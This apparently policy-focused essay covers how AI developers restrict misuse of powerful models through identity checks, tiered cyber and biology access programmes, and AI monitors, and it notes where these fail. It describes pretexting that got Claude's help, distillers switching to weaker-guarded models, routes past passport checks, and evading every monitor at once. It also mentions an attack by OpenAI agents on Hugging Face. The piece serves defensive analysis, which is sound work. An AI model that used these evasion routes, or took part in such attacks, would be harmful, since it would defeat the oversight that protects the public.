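Distillers and resellers often use several providers at once. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the Chinese company Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from one American company's model and had Anthropic's Claude grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because of that model's cyber safeguards and chose models it considered less protected. Better defences at one company may therefore lead distillers to switch to another.

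Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and some of those partners helped it confirm the February accusations. A shared list of suspicious payment cards or networks can stop a distiller from starting again elsewhere, but it also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a small business, that business could lose access to every provider on the same day and not know which one to appeal to. Providers can limit this harm by treating a shared signal as a reason to investigate and requiring evidence from their own service before they ban anyone. They can also ask a suspicious customer to prove their identity.

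## Deciding who may use powerful models: identity checks and verified access

Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a program may want to repair them or to break in through them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses a request like this to explain why restrictions meant for attackers also hinder honest security work. Because the request reads the same in either case, a filter cannot use it to determine who owns the program or what the person will do with the answer.

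Some providers therefore check the customer as well as the request. Know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity before giving or widening access, come from banking, where anti-money-laundering laws require them. OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API in April 2025. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that these checks verified the organisation but not its individual users. This is a serious gap if the attacker is one of those users.

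Passport checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts and help the police identify an account's owner, but they don't show what the owner intends.

### Programmes for security professionals

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations it had chosen access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

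An invitation list like this leaves out small testing firms and independent researchers, who can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Since 6 October the programme has had three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in February 2026 and now has two tiers under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
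|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Photo ID, plus business registration for organisations |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Proof of a security or testing record |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
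| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Defensive work, on some models | Identity or organisation check; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised testing, on newer and specialised models | Review of the organisation and its planned work |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the evidence applicants need. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document such as a client reference. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help just by claiming to work for security companies. A lone criminal would find these requirements expensive to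 fake, but an intelligence service could set up a real company, hire two certified testers and wait a year.

Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. Anthropic's filters for other subjects, such as biology, also stay on. Approved customers need separate approval to pass their access on to clients. A security firm can get permission to use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client receives only the finished work and never gives the model instructions.

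Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it removes the extra users. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can try again after seven days. This is fair to an honest firm that forgot a document, but a dishonest firm can use repeated applications to learn what evidence works.

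OpenAI's access rules vary by model as well as by person. Customers in the Daybreak Blue tier get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps the standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval. Neither tier permits testing a system without its owner's permission, and customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others.

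Individuals can lose Daybreak Blue access if their account no longer has a qualifying physical security key, and they must then verify their identity again. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. After correcting a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply. It did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check.

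OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and the company still applies its ordinary filters to approved customers.

### A separate service for dangerous biology

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a stricter arrangement for biology in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models. The proposal assumes that a determined user may be able to trick any single model. The developer would therefore remove virology and similar subjects from the training data and check that the resulting model has little knowledge of them. It would then train a second version on the removed material and offer it as a separate service. Customers would have to show a document such as a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price, which would discourage casual use and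 help pay for monitoring.

Several AI monitors check the requests and answers. Some see only the request, some see only the answer, and others see a version with parts removed or reworded, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. Experts then read the exchanges that the monitors rate most suspicious. If they find an attempt to make a weapon, the developer permanently bans the customer and informs the FBI. It also bans anyone who tries to trick the model, whatever the subject.

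Greenblatt calculated that the monitors could be quite poor and still work. Suppose that an attacker needs 100 answers, that experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and that each harmful request has a 5% chance of being among them. The chance that the experts see at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

Unlike in the two-filter example, repeated tries help the defender here, because the attacker has to escape 100 times in a row.

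The result depends on how many answers the attacker needs. The chance of catching the attacker falls to 79% if 30 are enough and to 40% if 10 are. Greenblatt thought a handful of answers probably wouldn't help much, but accepted that whether the plan works could depend on this. The calculation also assumes that each request independently has a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught, which would not hold if the attacker found wording that deceives the model and all the monitors. The experts must also read the flagged requests in time, so Greenblatt suggests pausing customers who have many requests waiting for review.

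Even checks that are 99.4% reliable would probably let through about one in 200 attackers. Under Greenblatt's proposal, the developer would have to close the service or make its checks much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the model.

Some AI developers now run access programs that resemble parts of this plan. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the proposed research to fit the institution's mission, so proof of identity alone is not enough. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government.

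But Anthropic has not removed the dangerous knowledge from its public model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use, as the same model with different safeguards. When an ordinary customer asks Fable for help with life-science research, the request goes to one of the company's Opus models instead. Anyone who got past those safeguards could get the same knowledge from Fable as from Mythos, without an identity check. In Greenblatt's design, the public model would contain little of that knowledge, but it would also be less useful to students and doctors. Greenblatt did not think the design would work for hacking, because the main model would probably have that ability anyway.

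### Three ways past the passport check

A customer can show a real passport and still lie about why they want access. The main benefit of an identity check is that it limits how many accounts an attacker can open. In the earlier example of two account checks, an attacker with ten accounts had a 69% chance of getting at least one past both. With only one account, the chance falls to 11%. This benefit disappears if the attacker can get more identities. The platform that sought help with chikungunya research was back within days under new identities, and an attacker with accomplices can use their passports. Under OpenAI's biology terms, a false answer on the application is a serious breach of contract, which may deter a company with a reputation to protect but not somebody planning to kill thousands of people.

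Someone who steals an account after the identity check gains its verified access. The developer may then ban the victim and report them to the FBI. Physical security keys help because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in, and OpenAI has required them from individuals in Daybreak since 1 October. Anthropic's Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and will stop allowing API keys altogether on 15 December. The seven-day limit makes a stolen key less useful to someone who resells access, but a thief who sends one request a second could get Greenblatt's 100 answers in under two minutes. Malicious software on the customer's computer could also wait until the customer logs in and then use the account. Monitoring would then have to detect requests that don't fit the customer, such as sudden questions about an unrelated toxin from a vaccine laboratory's account.

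The hardest case is a malicious employee of a vetted customer, because the employee has a genuine login and a plausible reason to ask. Greenblatt's plan includes a check on each user, but Anthropic lets an approved organisation add its own staff, up to a limit, without a new application. Suppose 1,000 approved organisations each have 75 users, and 1 user in 10,000 is malicious. The service would then have seven or eight malicious users.

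The provider therefore depends partly on its customers' defences against their own insiders. OpenAI's biology terms list regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers. In both cases the customer declares that it has these controls, and a careless organisation can declare controls it lacks, as Ding was able to sign a false affidavit.

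The provider's monitoring matters more here because it can work even if the employer notices nothing. It is most useful when every employee has a personal login. If a hospital's security team shares one API key, for example, the provider may have to choose between cutting off the whole team and leaving the attacker connected. Anthropic's higher tiers do not allow API keys, which makes this situation less likely.

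### What the law requires

Existing laws deal more with a developer's security than with its customers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect the models and the computers they run on, and lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026. One way for a company to show that it meets the Act's requirements is to follow the voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and to look for signs of tampering in training data. The code lists restricting a model to vetted users as one possible safeguard but does not require it.

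California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and bars them from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not require them to ask customers for identification.

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This was the strictest rule on customers so far, and it lasted less than three weeks. According to Fortune (2026), it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to disable both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed a way to check users' nationality.

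The government withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order applied to both insiders and customers. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the order would have blocked a foreign engineer using one to repair a hospital's software while letting an American criminal keep using it.

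An executive order issued the same month set up a government review of advanced models before their release, which is voluntary for developers. *AI: The Washington Report* (July 2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal, which has not been adopted, concerns companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software, so it would cover a foreigner who rents machines to run a downloaded model, but probably not one who sends questions to Claude.

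The bills in Congress mostly address the developer or the model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three that could affect insiders or customers:

- The FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations assess developers' practices, and would let the commerce secretary restrict a company whose actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor could examine how a company vets its staff and customers.
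- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way of shutting down advanced systems, which could include cutting off users.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would ask NIST for guidance on tracking AI agents and verifying who built them.

As WLRN describes them, none of the three would require a provider to check the identity of everyone who uses its model. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. A revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

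Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for rules on advanced models but uncertainty about their scope and timing. States may act first, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

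### Privacy, exclusion and power

Verified access requires customers to give up some privacy. Anthropic checks their identity and, by default, keeps their conversations with Mythos models for 30 days. A security tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client has not yet repaired, so the records would be worth stealing. Greenblatt replies that customers shouldn't expect requests to powerful models to be private, any more than emails to a contractor are.

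Anthropic plans a compromise for business customers, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records would stay on computers that the customer controls, where software would check them. By default, the customer's own staff, not Anthropic's, would read anything that needed a person's judgment. This should work reasonably well against one malicious employee, but not if the whole company is a front, because the attackers would then be reviewing their own alerts.

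The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Individuals cannot apply for the highest tiers at either company, and Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI's restricted biology model, GPT-Rosalind, was at first open only to business customers in the United States, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in June. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant might be compelled to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. The concern about compelled access is reasonable, but it can count against honest researchers because of the laws of the country they live in.

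Providers can include more people by giving them the model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and list flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot tell the model to write an attack. But a list of flaws also helps attackers, so the provider still needs to know that the customer is entitled to scan the code. Ownership is hard to establish for open-source software, which anyone can copy, and attackers might misuse the scanner as earlier attackers misused VirusTotal.

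These programmes also give providers a great deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells its own security software, so it may have to decide on applications from competitors. The company has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, which would be clearly better than a support desk that cannot explain a refusal. Involving the government limits the company's discretion but gives more power to officials, who in June ended all access to two models with one order.

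### Models that anyone can download

No provider can check who uses an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights and people can run it without an account. Greenblatt says the plan for a separate biology service does nothing about such models. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February, it expected open-weight models with strong hacking abilities to be widely available soon. By November, the UK's cyber security centre was reporting attacks that used cheap open models.

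Strict checks on hosted models may also push some honest users towards open models, as happened to Hugging Face's staff when they were investigating the July break-in. Quick approval for people dealing with an attack would reduce this problem, but an organisation that applies only after the attack has begun may get access too late. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, while the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half days.

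Hosted controls can still delay attackers, and Anthropic presents Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before similar models become widely available. For example, if open models catch up after nine months and a software company finds and repairs a flaw in three months, its users have six months to install the repair. Attackers won't be able to use the flaw against those who do.

The same nine months help less in biology, because people cannot install a patch against a new virus, and vaccines, better detection and controls on laboratory supplies may take years. Greenblatt therefore argues that developers should not publish the weights of a model that makes bioweapons much easier to build until defences against such weapons are strong enough, or until other steps in making them are difficult enough to stop an attacker. The developer has to decide this before release because it cannot recall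 published weights, whereas it can tighten a verified-access programme after a mistake.
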